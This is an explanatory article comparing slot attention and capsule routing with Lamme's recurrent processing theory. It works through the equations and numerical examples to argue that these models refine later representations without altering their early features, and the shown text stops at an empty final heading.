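# Slot Attention, Capsule Routing and Feedback to Early Visual Features: Do Object-Grouping Models Have Recurrent Processing in Lamme's Sense?

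## What are slots, capsules and recurrent processing?

Slot attention and capsule networks are two designs for artificial neural networks that sort the contents of an image into objects. Both work in a loop, in which the network makes a rough assignment of image features to objects and then revises it a few times. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory (RPT) to explain what separates conscious from unconscious seeing. His explanation also involves a loop, in which activity in higher areas of the visual cortex returns to lower areas and changes what the neurons there are doing. The loop in the models looks similar on a block diagram but differs in at least one respect: it never alters the early image features that it reads.

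### From pixels to a feature map

A computer receives a photograph of a cup in front of a book as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, and no number in the grid marks where the cup stops and the book begins. A vision model's encoder turns these pixels into a more useful form. The encoder is usually a convolutional neural network or a vision transformer. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge at a certain angle, and each later layer applies more filters to the results of the one before. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, describe this design as a hierarchy of filters that repeat at every position in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between them.

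The output is a feature map, a grid with one list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each location. The vector at the rim of the cup might represent a curved edge and a pale glaze, and one on the cover of the book might represent a straight edge and some print, although the individual numbers in a trained network rarely have such tidy meanings. The map still follows the layout of the image, so the book cover appears as two patches, one on each side of the cup that hides its middle. A person sees a single book that continues behind the cup. According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, a standard convolutional network does not divide the scene into objects, and it names them well largely by pooling local texture.

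A latent vector is a list of numbers that a model computes internally, rather than one supplied as input or as a correct answer. Feature vectors are latent vectors in this sense, but in work on object grouping the term usually refers to the few compact vectors computed later, each of which should describe a whole object. One might hold the colour, shape and position of the cup, and another those of the book.

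### Slots and capsules

A slot is a latent vector meant to hold one object, but it isn't assigned to a particular object in advance. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced slot attention as an interface between a feature map and a small set of slots. In the photograph, one slot would ideally hold the cup, another the book and a third the table. All slots share one format, so any of them can take any object. The number of slots can also change after training, and Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven and then ran it with eleven on more crowded scenes. They liken slots to the object files of cognitive psychology. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed that the visual system opens a file, or temporary record, for each object and keeps it open while the object's apparent properties change, as when onlookers in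 the Superman film take the same flying thing for a bird and then for a plane.

A slot represents a whole object only if something in training encourages it to. In the unsupervised version of the model, a decoder draws a partial image from each slot and combines these into a reconstruction of the original image, and training rewards a close match. The slots are a few short vectors that must hold everything the decoder needs, which favours a compact division of the scene, and objects are often a good way to divide it. The model updates the slots over several rounds, three in the original experiments. The method has since spread well beyond those experiments, and *QASA* (2026) calls it a mainstream paradigm for learning about objects.

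Capsules are designed for a related task, working out which parts belong to which whole. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) defines a capsule as a group of neurons whose activity forms a vector describing one type of entity, such as an object or an object part. The vector's length gives the probability that the entity is present, and its direction gives properties such as position, size and orientation. In a network that Sabour and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, each digit capsule had sixteen numbers, one of which almost always encoded the digit's width. Lower capsules represent parts, higher capsules represent larger wholes, and an iterative procedure called routing determines how much each lower capsule contributes to each higher one. For example, capsules for a handle and a rim should both contribute to a capsule for a cup if the handle and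 rim are positioned as they would be on a single cup.

Each capsule represents one type of thing, while a slot can represent any type. The top layer of the digit network has one capsule for each of the ten digits, so it cannot represent two 3s in the same image, and Sabour and colleagues excluded such images from their data. A slot model can represent two identical cups by giving each its own slot.

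### Connections in the visual cortex

Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus, a relay station, and reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. A neuron in V1 has a small receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a suitable stimulus makes it fire. Many V1 neurons respond to an edge of a particular orientation in that region, such as a short stretch of the book's spine. Signals then go on to V2 and V3 and divide into two broad streams, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018). The ventral stream runs through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, where some neurons respond selectively to complex shapes or to faces. The dorsal stream runs towards the parietal lobe and includes MT, also called V5. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of unconscious priming, gives the usual examples of specialisation,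 V4 for colour and MT for motion. Areas near the start of this order are called "early" or "lower", and those further along are called "later" or "higher". The order is a simplification, since Lamme counts some 30 to 40 visual areas and many of them have links in several directions.

Those links come in three kinds. Feedforward connections run from lower areas to higher ones, as from V1 to V4. Feedback connections run the other way, so V4 can influence V1. Horizontal connections join neurons within one area, such as two V1 neurons whose receptive fields lie along the same edge of the book. Peters and Kriegeskorte review evidence that V1 neurons tuned to edges in line with each other have stronger excitatory links than other V1 neurons do. Lamme counts both feedback and horizontal connections as recurrent. This matters for the models because a network could have one without the other.

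Because of these extra connections, a neuron's response depends on more than what lies inside its receptive field. The same short edge can produce different responses depending on the scene around it, an effect neuroscientists call contextual modulation. Lamme, Supèr and Spekreijse, in *Feedforward, horizontal, and feedback processing in the visual cortex* (1998), attributed it to horizontal interactions within areas and to feedback from higher areas.

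Convolutional networks take their basic design from this hierarchy, and after training on object categories, their internal activity somewhat resembles activity in the ventral stream. This gives some support for comparing an encoder to early visual cortex. But Peters and Kriegeskorte point out that standard convolutional networks have only feedforward connections, not horizontal or feedback ones.

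### Conscious seeing, and reporting it

Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like for someone to have an experience, such as how the blue of a cup looks to the person seeing it. Report is what the person does to convey the experience, such as saying "I see a cup" or pressing a button. Philosophers use the term access consciousness for information that is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Researchers rely heavily on reports to find out what people experience, but an experience and its report may be different things. For example, someone whose attention is elsewhere might have a visual experience of a book and fail to mention it, though this is disputed. The July 2026 review *Consciousness in the Brain* finds no universal agreement on how to define these terms or how they relate.

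Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is Lamme's theory of phenomenal consciousness. When an image arrives, a feedforward sweep carries activity from V1 through the higher visual areas, which extract features and even categories such as "face". Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, while neurons within each area exchange signals horizontally. According to Lamme, this recurrent processing produces conscious seeing and may suffice for it without attention or report.

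In the example, the sweep would be enough for V1 neurons to register edges and for neurons further up to signal "cup". It would not yet produce what Lamme calls perceptual organisation, the grouping of features into objects and the separation of a figure from its background. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) argues that a cell signalling the category "face" does not amount to seeing a face, in which the colour, shape and depth all belong to one thing. Lamme's claims have become firmer over time. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), Lamme and Roelfsema wrote only that the sweep is "probably incapable" of yielding awareness and that recurrent processing is necessary "in many cases". In his part of a debate that Mudrik, Boly and colleagues published in 2025 as *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Lamme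 holds that the sweep is unconscious however far it reaches.

Blindsight shows why V1 is so important here. Some people with damage to V1 can still respond to objects they say they cannot see. *The nature of blindsight* reports Lamme's explanation that feedforward signals bypass V1 to reach higher areas and support this remaining ability, while the damage to V1 prevents the experience of seeing the objects.

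RPT is one of several theories of consciousness, and the debate that Mudrik and colleagues published ended with more controversy than agreement, even about what such a theory should explain. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* also raises an objection specific to RPT. If recurrent processing is the mark of experience even in people who report none, it is hard to see what independent evidence could test the theory. If RPT is false, an artificial network could have recurrent processing in Lamme's sense and still experience nothing, so whether it has such processing is a narrower question than whether it is conscious.

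### The question about the models

Slot attention revises its slots, and capsule routing revises the higher capsules and the strength of their links to the lower ones. Neither changes the feature map that the encoder first computed. This is one-way refinement, in which later vectors are repeatedly updated using earlier ones but don't affect them. In the photograph, the slot for the book can improve over three rounds while the vectors at the book's edges keep their starting values. The cortex has modulating feedback, which means that a signal from a later stage can change activity at an earlier stage while the same image is still being processed.

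The words "fixed" and "feedback" can be confusing here. For RPT, the relevant question is whether an encoder's activity is fixed while it processes a single image. Locatello and colleagues trained their encoder with the rest of the model, but its output for a given photograph stays the same while the slots change. "Fixed" can also mean that the encoder's connection weights stay the same throughout training, which is what concerns Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* when they criticise slot attention methods for being unable to fine-tune the encoder. Sabour and colleagues describe top-down feedback in capsule routing, but they mean adjusting the coefficients that link lower capsules to higher ones.

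The models iterate, but their early features do not change. Whether that difference is decisive depends on what counts as recurrent processing outside a brain, and the published statements of RPT support different answers. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states the theory for any system, and requires that the system feed information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. The summary table in Mudrik and colleagues' paper, which the theories' proponents prepared, gives feedback-mediated modulation of early visual cortex as an example of the interactions RPT refers to. The same table classes RPT as a form of functionalism, roughly the view that what a system does matters more than what it is made of, and describes the relevant functions as ones that "happen to be" performed by recurrent interactions in most brains.

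RPT can therefore be read in three ways. On the anatomical reading, a system has recurrent processing only if its later stages change the activity of its earlier stages. On the algorithmic reading, which is weaker, it is enough that the system repeatedly applies the same operation to a changing state, wherever in the system that state is. On the functional reading, the system only has to perform perceptual organisation and inference, by any mechanism.

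## What changes, and what stays fixed, while slot attention runs?

Slot attention runs its encoder once per image, before the loop over the slots. For the original experiments on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, Locatello and colleagues used a small encoder with four convolutional layers and filters five pixels wide. In the unsupervised experiments, it produced a vector of 64 numbers for every pixel of a 128-by-128 image, giving 16,384 feature vectors to divide among seven slots. Each vector depends on a patch of the image 17 pixels wide, plus a code for its position. The two ends of a large object can be further apart than that, so only the slots can relate them.

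### One round of the algorithm

Call the feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$. Before the first round, the model multiplies each feature vector by two learned matrices to obtain a key and a value:

$$k_i = W_k x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v x_i$$

A feature's key determines which slots it goes to, and its value is what it contributes to them. The slots start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learned in training. They differ only by chance at first, so which slot ends up with the cup can vary from run to run.

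Each round begins by turning every slot into a query, $q_j = W_q s_j$, and scoring every feature against every slot:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot q_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. $D$ is the length of the vectors, and dividing by its square root stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. A softmax then turns the scores into attention:

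$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the attention weights for each feature add up to one across the slots. If the slot for the book gets more weight on a feature, the other slots get less. The literature calls this competition between slots, and in the original model it is the only way one slot can affect another. A standard transformer normalises over the inputs instead. When Locatello and colleagues tried that, each slot's attention became independent of the other slots and the model did much worse.

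Next, each slot collects a weighted mean of the values:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v_i}{\sum_i A_{ij}}$$

Because this is a mean and not a sum, a slot that covers the whole table doesn't receive a larger update than one that covers the cup. The last step combines the weighted mean with the slot's old contents:

$$s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + \mathrm{MLP}(s_j)$$

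The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network with learned gates that set how much of each old number to keep and how much to replace. The MLP, an ordinary small feedforward network, adds a further correction. Both handle each slot separately, using the same weights for all of them. (The formulas leave out some layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within a vector, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

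The next round starts with new slots and therefore new queries, but it uses the old keys and values.

| Quantity | While the model processes one image |
|---|---|
| Feature vectors $x_i$ | Fixed |
| Keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ | Fixed |
| Weights of the encoder, projections, GRU and MLP | Fixed |
| Slots $s_j$ | Recomputed every round |
| Queries $q_j$ | Recomputed every round |
| Scores $M_{ij}$ and attention $A_{ij}$ | Recomputed every round |
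| Weighted means $u_j$ | Recomputed every round |

The pseudocode in the original paper is slightly misleading because it puts the key and value projections inside the loop. Their input features don't change, so these projections would give the same result on every iteration. Google Research's (2024) code computes the keys and values before the loop and only the queries inside it.

Three rounds are usually enough. In the first, a slot's attention still covers parts of several objects, and by the second it is mostly on one. A trained model can also run for more rounds than it did in training. When Locatello and colleagues went from three rounds to five, results improved considerably on crowded scenes and very little on sparse ones. Estimates of position sometimes got worse, since the training loss used only the third round's output. The extra rounds don't involve the encoder, so any improvement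 comes from assigning the same features to slots more accurately.

The loop combines features only in the weighted mean, and the result goes into a slot rather than forming a new feature. The loop also treats the features as an unordered set. Shuffling all 16,384 vectors would not change the final contents of the slots, given the same starting slots. Information about position comes only from the code the encoder added to each vector. Neighbouring features along the edge of the book therefore have no special link inside the loop, unlike V1 neurons tuned to edges in line with each other.

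### Moving centres and stationary data

The procedure closely resembles k-means, a method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. K-means starts with a guess at the centre of each cluster, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. In soft k-means, a point can belong partly to several clusters. In slot attention, the features are the data points, the slots are the centres and the attention values are the partial memberships.

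Locatello and colleagues showed that slot attention without its learned parts is soft k-means with a dot product in place of the usual distance. In this version, the projections and layer normalisation do nothing, and the weighted mean replaces the old slot. Removing the learned parts lowered the score on a measure of agreement with the true grouping from 98.8% to 75.5%.

A slot in the original model is essentially a cluster centre, so it can't distinguish two groups of features with the same mean but different spreads. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates a mean, a variance and an overall weight for each cluster. All three change from round to round, but the features stay fixed after passing through a small network once, before the first round.

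Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Meta-probabilistic Modeling*, treat each image as a small dataset. On their account, the attention values approximate the probability that a location belongs to each cluster, and the rounds approximately maximise the likelihood of the data under a clustering model. They argue that this implicit statistical model explains most of slot attention's success, more than the attention mechanism does. This is an interpretation, and a learned GRU update is not guaranteed to increase any likelihood. But the interpretation does explain why the design keeps the features fixed. The features are the data that the clusters are supposed to account for, so moving them towards the cluster centres would give a closer fit, but to different data.

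Nothing in the update rule itself favours grouping by object, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the module could just as well cluster features by colour or image region.

### A numerical example

We can work through the stripped-down version by hand with three features, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). The first two might come from the cup and the third from the book. The slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Because these vectors are so short, we multiply the scores by 5 instead of dividing them by $\sqrt{D}$, so that each feature's attention weight is clearly larger for one slot than for the other.

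The first feature has a dot product of 0.6 with the first slot and 0.4 with the second, so its scores are 3 and 2. The first slot's share of it is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + e^{2}} = 0.731$$

The same calculation gives the first slot 0.646 of the second feature and 0.269 of the third. The second slot gets the remainders, 0.269, 0.354 and 0.731. The first slot then moves to the weighted mean:

$$\frac{0.731\,(1, 0) + 0.646\,(0.8, 0.2) + 0.269\,(0, 1)}{0.731 + 0.646 + 0.269} = (0.758, 0.242)$$

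Repeating this for both slots gives the following.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot's attention to the three features | – | 0.731, 0.646, 0.269 | 0.852, 0.741, 0.148 | 0.939, 0.838, 0.061 |
| First slot after the round | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.758, 0.242) | (0.830, 0.170) | (0.876, 0.124) |
| Second slot after the round | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.408, 0.592) | (0.282, 0.718) | (0.164, 0.836) |
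| First feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second feature | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Third feature | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The second slot barely moves in the first round because it has sizeable shares of both cup features. Once the first slot has taken more of those shares, the second slot moves towards the book. Ordinary k-means, which assigns each point to a single cluster, would have put the slots at (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1) after one round.

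The first slot's share of the second feature rises from 0.646 to 0.838, partly because the first feature has pulled that slot closer to both features. So the first feature influences the second through the slots, but it changes only the second feature's assignment. Someone recording the second feature itself from round to round, as a physiologist records a neuron, would see no change.

The example also shows that slots affect each other. If the second slot had started at (0, 1), the first slot's initial share of the first feature would have been 0.953 instead of 0.731, even though that slot and that feature would have been the same.

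### Training gradients and reconstructions

Information from the slots does travel back to the encoder during training. After the last round, the decoder reconstructs the image and the training program measures the error. The program then computes gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It works backwards from the output, through the rounds of slot attention and into the layers of the encoder. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. Locatello and colleagues did this 500,000 times for object discovery, with 64 images in each batch.

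Backpropagation runs from later stages to earlier ones, as feedback does, but the resulting updates change the encoder's weights, not its activity, and happen only after the model has finished with the images in the batch. If the photograph of the cup and book comes up again later in training, the encoder will produce a slightly different feature map for it. The closest counterpart in the brain is therefore learning, in which connections between neurons grow stronger or weaker, rather than modulating feedback.

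Refining the slots doesn't depend on gradients. After training, the model still refines them round by round without computing any gradients. Even during training, most rounds can do without them. Sending gradients back through many rounds tends to make training unstable, so Jia, Liu and Huang (2022), in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization*, run the usual rounds with gradients blocked and then add one round that lets them through. Blocking the gradients doesn't change how the earlier rounds sort the features. Zhang and Wang also separate refinement from training, with an inner loop that fits the clusters to one image while every network is held fixed, and an outer loop that trains the networks.

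The model does not use the decoder's reconstruction to process the image again, though the reconstruction can also look like feedback because it has the layout of the original image and depends on what the slots contain. In the Google Research code, the encoder processes the image once, the slots go through all their rounds, and the decoder then produces a reconstruction that the program returns as an output. The reconstruction is compared with the original image during training, to calculate the error for the gradients.

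The rounds work without a decoder. Locatello and colleagues also trained a version without reconstruction, in which a small classifier predicts each object's position, shape, colour, size and material from its slot. This version runs the same loop, and its attention still separates the objects.

An earlier model, IODINE, included the decoder in its loop. In each round it decoded its current guess, compared it with the image pixel by pixel, and ran another encoding step on the outcome. Slot attention replaced this cycle with a single encoding step, mainly for efficiency. With eight graphics processors, training on the simpler CLEVR scenes took about 24 hours instead of about seven days. The one-way design was therefore chosen over a known alternative in which later results affect what the encoder receives.

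### Later slot models

Much of the work since 2020 has gone into better features, decoders and ways of managing the slots. DINOSAUR, which brought slot attention to everyday photographs, takes its features from a frozen vision transformer that was pretrained on many images. These features interact inside the transformer, but only before the slot attention loop starts. The two visible parts of the book cover could therefore affect each other's vectors before the loop, but not during it.

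DINOSAUR's decoder also looks more like a feedback pathway. It reconstructs the pretrained encoder's features instead of the pixels (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026, *When Slots Compete*), so the slots are decoded into a prediction of the same feature map that they read. DINOSAUR uses this prediction only to calculate the training error, whereas a brain-like model might use it to adjust the map. SPOT, a successor, adds a second copy of the model that learns to match the object masks the first copy produces, but this too is a training signal. Unfreezing the encoder would also affect only training, by letting gradients reach the encoder's weights.

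Several recent models change the set of slots. When the number of slots is fixed, a model often splits one object between two of them, so Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots whose attention overlaps heavily. They do this after the third round, averaging the two slots in proportion to how much attention each has. They tested the method in DINOSAUR, SPOT and SlotDiffusion, the last of which has a different kind of decoder. Merging changes how many slots reach the decoder but does not change the features.

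A model from 2025 does alter its features between rounds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSlot*, run slot attention twice. After the first run, the model matches each slot to a stored library of typical objects and discards duplicates. During the second run it adds random noise to the features before each round, with a standard deviation of

$$\alpha_t = \sigma_{\text{noise}}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T-1}\right)$$

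where $t$ counts the rounds from zero and $T$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds, the noise has its full strength in the first, half strength in the second and none in the third. The authors introduce it as a training aid that encourages the slots to explore before they settle. So the features that the slots read are not strictly constant here, but the noise has nothing to do with what the slots contain. If the slots held different objects, the noise would come from the same distribution. A changing feature map is therefore not enough for modulating feedback.

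*Bootstrapping Top-down Information for Self-modulating Slot Attention* (Kim, Kim and Kwak, 2024) describes a partial exception. Its model uses the results of a first pass to rescale the values for a second pass, but the keys and the encoder's output remain unchanged.

Video models could also provide feedback by letting slots from one frame influence how the encoder processes the next. SAVi, an early extension of slot attention to video, carries its slots forward, so the slot for the cup starts each new frame with information from the previous one. But the encoder processes each frame from its pixels alone, and its output then updates the slots.

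Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Slot State Space Models*, built a more elaborate model with the same separation between encoder and slots. A convolutional encoder turns each frame into a feature map. The slots then pass through a stack of layers, and in every layer they take their keys and values from that frame's original map. Each slot also keeps a running state that summarises its own past, and the slots exchange information directly through self-attention, which the 2020 model did not allow. All the recurrence, both within a slot over time and, indirectly, between slots, takes place after the encoder. If a hand lifts the cup halfway through the video, the model's record of where the cup used to be can affect its slots in the next frame, but the encoder produces the same feature map for that frame as it would if the video began there.

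## Does capsule routing alter the lower capsules?

Capsule networks also compute their early features once and then run a loop on top of them. In Sabour and colleagues' digit network, two convolutional layers turn the image into 1,152 primary capsules, each a vector of eight numbers. Routing takes place only between these lower capsules and the ten higher ones, called digit capsules. The first convolutional layer outputs single numbers, which have no direction to compare, so there is no routing between it and the primary capsules.

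### Routing by agreement

Call the output of lower capsule $i$ $u_i$. Before the loop starts, the network multiplies this output by a separate learned matrix for each higher capsule $j$:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\, u_i$$

The result is a prediction vector, an estimate of what capsule $j$'s output should be if part $i$ belongs to it. The matrix from handle to cup can encode where a cup sits relative to its handle, so the handle's position gives a predicted position for the cup. The rim's position gives another prediction, which may not match the first.

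The loop then works out how much of each prediction to use. Every pair of capsules has a score $b_{ij}$, called a logit, which starts at zero. A softmax turns the logits into coupling coefficients:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}$$

The sum runs over the higher capsules, which therefore compete for each lower capsule as slots compete for features. Each higher capsule adds up its weighted predictions and squashes the total:

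$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

Squashing keeps the direction of the vector and brings its length below one, so that the length can serve as a probability. Finally, the network measures the agreement between each prediction and the higher capsule's output with a dot product, and adds it to the logit:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j$$

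The next round starts from the new logits. The published procedure takes the predictions $\hat{u}_{j|i}$ as input, and its loop never changes them or $u_i$.

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds of routing. In a trained digit network, the logits changed by an average of 0.007 in the second round and 0.00001 in the fifth. The extra rounds made little difference on single digits, where the error rate fell from 0.29% with one round to 0.25% with three. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the error rate fell from 7.5% to 5.2%, so the loop helped more when the network had to divide an image between two objects.

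### A cup or a bucket

Suppose a handle capsule outputs (0.5, 0) and a rim capsule outputs (0, 0.5). Of the two higher capsules, A represents cups and B represents buckets. After the matrix multiplications, both lower capsules predict (1, 0) for A. For B, the handle capsule predicts (0, 1) and the rim capsule predicts (0, −1), as if the bucket tilted in opposite directions.

All the logits start at zero, so every coupling is 0.5. A's weighted sum is (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0). B's two predictions cancel, and its output is zero. Each prediction for A then has a dot product of 0.5 with A's output, which raises its logit to 0.5, while the logits for B stay at zero. The new coupling to A is

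$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{0}} = 0.622$$

and A's output grows to 0.608. Another round of the same arithmetic brings the coupling to 0.752.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling of each lower capsule to A | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.752 |
| Coupling of each lower capsule to B | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.248 |
| Length of A's output | 0.5 | 0.608 | 0.693 |
| Length of B's output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
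| Handle capsule's output | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Rim capsule's output | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Both predictions for A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Handle's and rim's predictions for B | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) |

A's output and the couplings to A reinforce each other, but the lower capsules stay exactly as they were.

### Expectation-maximisation routing

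*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaced this procedure with a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters, much as k-means does. Each capsule now has a pose and a separate activation. The pose is a 4-by-4 matrix that can represent how the object is placed relative to the viewer, and the activation is the probability that the object is present. A lower capsule's pose $M_i$ produces a vote for each higher capsule, $V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$, which takes the place of the earlier prediction vector.

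Each higher capsule is a Gaussian cluster of votes. One half of a round, the M-step, refits the cluster. Its mean, which becomes the higher capsule's pose, is

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i a_i R_{ij} V_{ij}}{\sum_i a_i R_{ij}}$$

where $a_i$ is the lower capsule's activation and $R_{ij}$ is the share of it assigned to capsule $j$. The M-step also recomputes the cluster's variance and the higher capsule's activation, $a_j$, which tends to be high when many votes fall close together. The E-step then reassigns the lower capsules:

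$$R_{ij} = \frac{a_j\, p_j(V_{ij})}{\sum_k a_k\, p_k(V_{ik})}$$

Here $p_j(V_{ij})$ is the probability density of the vote under capsule $j$'s Gaussian. So EM routing recomputes the assignments and everything about the higher capsules, but leaves the lower capsules' poses, activations and votes unchanged. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from different angles, the test error fell from 9.7% with one routing round to 1.8% with three, then rose to 3.9% with five.

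This network has several capsule layers, so a capsule in the middle is a higher capsule in one pair of layers and a lower capsule in the next. It changes while it is the higher capsule. But in Hinton and colleagues' method, routing between one pair of layers finishes before routing between the next pair starts, so the middle layer already has its final values when the layer above becomes active.

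They also explain why routing must not adjust the transformation matrices. If it could, it could shrink them all to zero, which would make every vote identical and the clusters fit perfectly. They therefore train the matrices separately, using labelled images. A loop that could move the lower poses purely to improve the fit would presumably have a similar shortcut. Slot attention avoids this problem by treating its features as data.

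Part of the paper's appendix comes close to describing modulating feedback. The statistically correct way to judge an assignment would be to map the higher capsule's mean back through the inverse of the transformation matrix, giving a top-down prediction of the lower capsule's pose, and compare that prediction with the actual pose. Hinton and colleagues left this out because it would require inverting the matrices and repeating the multiplication in every round. Even if they had included it, the comparison would have decided only where the lower capsule's vote went, and would not have changed the lower capsule's pose.

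### Is routing top-down?

There is still a good case for calling routing top-down, as Sabour and colleagues do. Hinton and colleagues write that a higher capsule "sends feedback" to the lower capsules in its receptive field. This wording has a basis in how routing works, because the cup capsule's output is used to update the logits and so helps determine how much of the handle capsule's output the cup capsule receives in the next round.

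Routing's effect on perception can also look like feedback. When a network trained by Sabour and colleagues processed an 8 overlapping a 1, a loop of the 8 could have been a 0, but the 0 capsule stayed inactive because the 8 already accounted for that loop. A part's role thus depended on the interpretation of the whole. Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020) used capsules to model visual crowding in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*. They call the routing loop "equivalent to recurrent processing" and describe a network with one routing round as purely feedforward. They are right on the algorithmic reading of RPT.

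The anatomical reading requires feedback that changes the response of the sending unit. Routing instead changes the gains of the connections, which are the factors by which they multiply signals. Each coupling coefficient is the gain of one connection, so the handle capsule's connection to the cup capsule has its own gain, as does its connection to the bucket capsule. The handle capsule's response, $u_i$, is a single vector that is the same for every capsule that receives it.

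If a unit had only one outgoing connection, these would have the same effect on the receiver. They could have different effects on a third stage that also receives the lower capsules' outputs. In the example, we could attach a small handle detector to the handle capsule and compare two versions of the network. The first uses ordinary routing. In the second, the couplings stay at 0.5, but after each round the network multiplies the original outputs of both lower capsules by one plus the length of A's latest output.

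| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing changes the connections** | | | |
| Length of handle's contribution to A | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.752 |
| Length of handle's contribution to B | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.248 |
| Length of handle's output, as the detector reads it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Feedback changes the response** | | | |
| Length of handle's contribution to A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.846 |
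| Length of handle's contribution to B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.846 |
| Length of handle's output, as the detector reads it | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.846 |

In the first version, the detector's input would be the same if A and B didn't exist. In the second, the detector and B both receive a stronger signal because the network has found a cup, even though B is the wrong answer. Since a capsule's length stands for the probability that its part is present, the second network also assigns a higher probability to there being a handle. Ordinary routing can determine which object the handle belongs to, but it never changes the evidence for the handle, which stays at 0.5.

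An electrode recording from a neuron in V1 picks up that neuron's own firing, not the weight that a neuron in V4 gives to it. Contextual modulation in such a recording is therefore evidence that the V1 neuron's response has changed, which is a kind of change that capsule routing does not produce in the lower capsules.

Each weighted prediction belongs to a pair of capsules, so no single weighted value could be called the handle capsule's activity. One could still argue that the weighted predictions are the activity that counts in the original digit network, because it has no third stage and only the digit capsules receive the primary capsules' output. But that argument would also make almost any attention mechanism count as feedback, including slot attention.

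Changes in connection gain could still be biologically realistic. Sabour and colleagues point to earlier models of visual cortex with dynamic connections, including a 1993 model of attention by Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen that routes information in this way. A brain could well use both mechanisms, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### When all the layers update together

The networks discussed so far finish one layer before starting the next, so a higher layer cannot affect a lower one. Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*. Their network routes through the layers in order once, and from the second round onwards it updates all of them at the same time, which they call concurrent routing. This seems similar to the cortex, where higher areas are active while lower areas are still responding.

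Their inference procedure shows which layers affect which. Write $P^L_t$ for the poses in capsule layer $L$ after round $t$, with the primary capsules as layer 1. From the second round, the update is

$$P^{L+1}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Routing}\left(P^{L}_{t},\; P^{L+1}_{t}\right)$$

Each layer above the primary capsules updates using the layer below and its own previous state, but not the layer above. Deleting everything above the second layer would therefore leave that layer's values unchanged at every step. The primary capsules don't update at all, since the network computes them once from the output of a convolutional backbone.

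In concurrent routing, the middle layers are still changing when the layers above use their outputs, so the network has to recompute the middle layers' votes in every round. The third layer's response, for example, would change while the image stays the same. But the causes of that change lie below the layer or within it. Capsules in the same layer influence one another because they compete for the same votes. Sequential routing also has this competition, which is the closest either method comes to the horizontal interactions that Lamme counts as recurrent. It never occurs among the primary capsules.

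Tsai and colleagues found that extra rounds of routing improved accuracy when the routing was concurrent, but not when it was sequential. With a strong convolutional backbone, their network correctly classified 95.14% of test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. A standard convolutional network with about six times as many parameters scored 95.11%.

### Capsules since 2020

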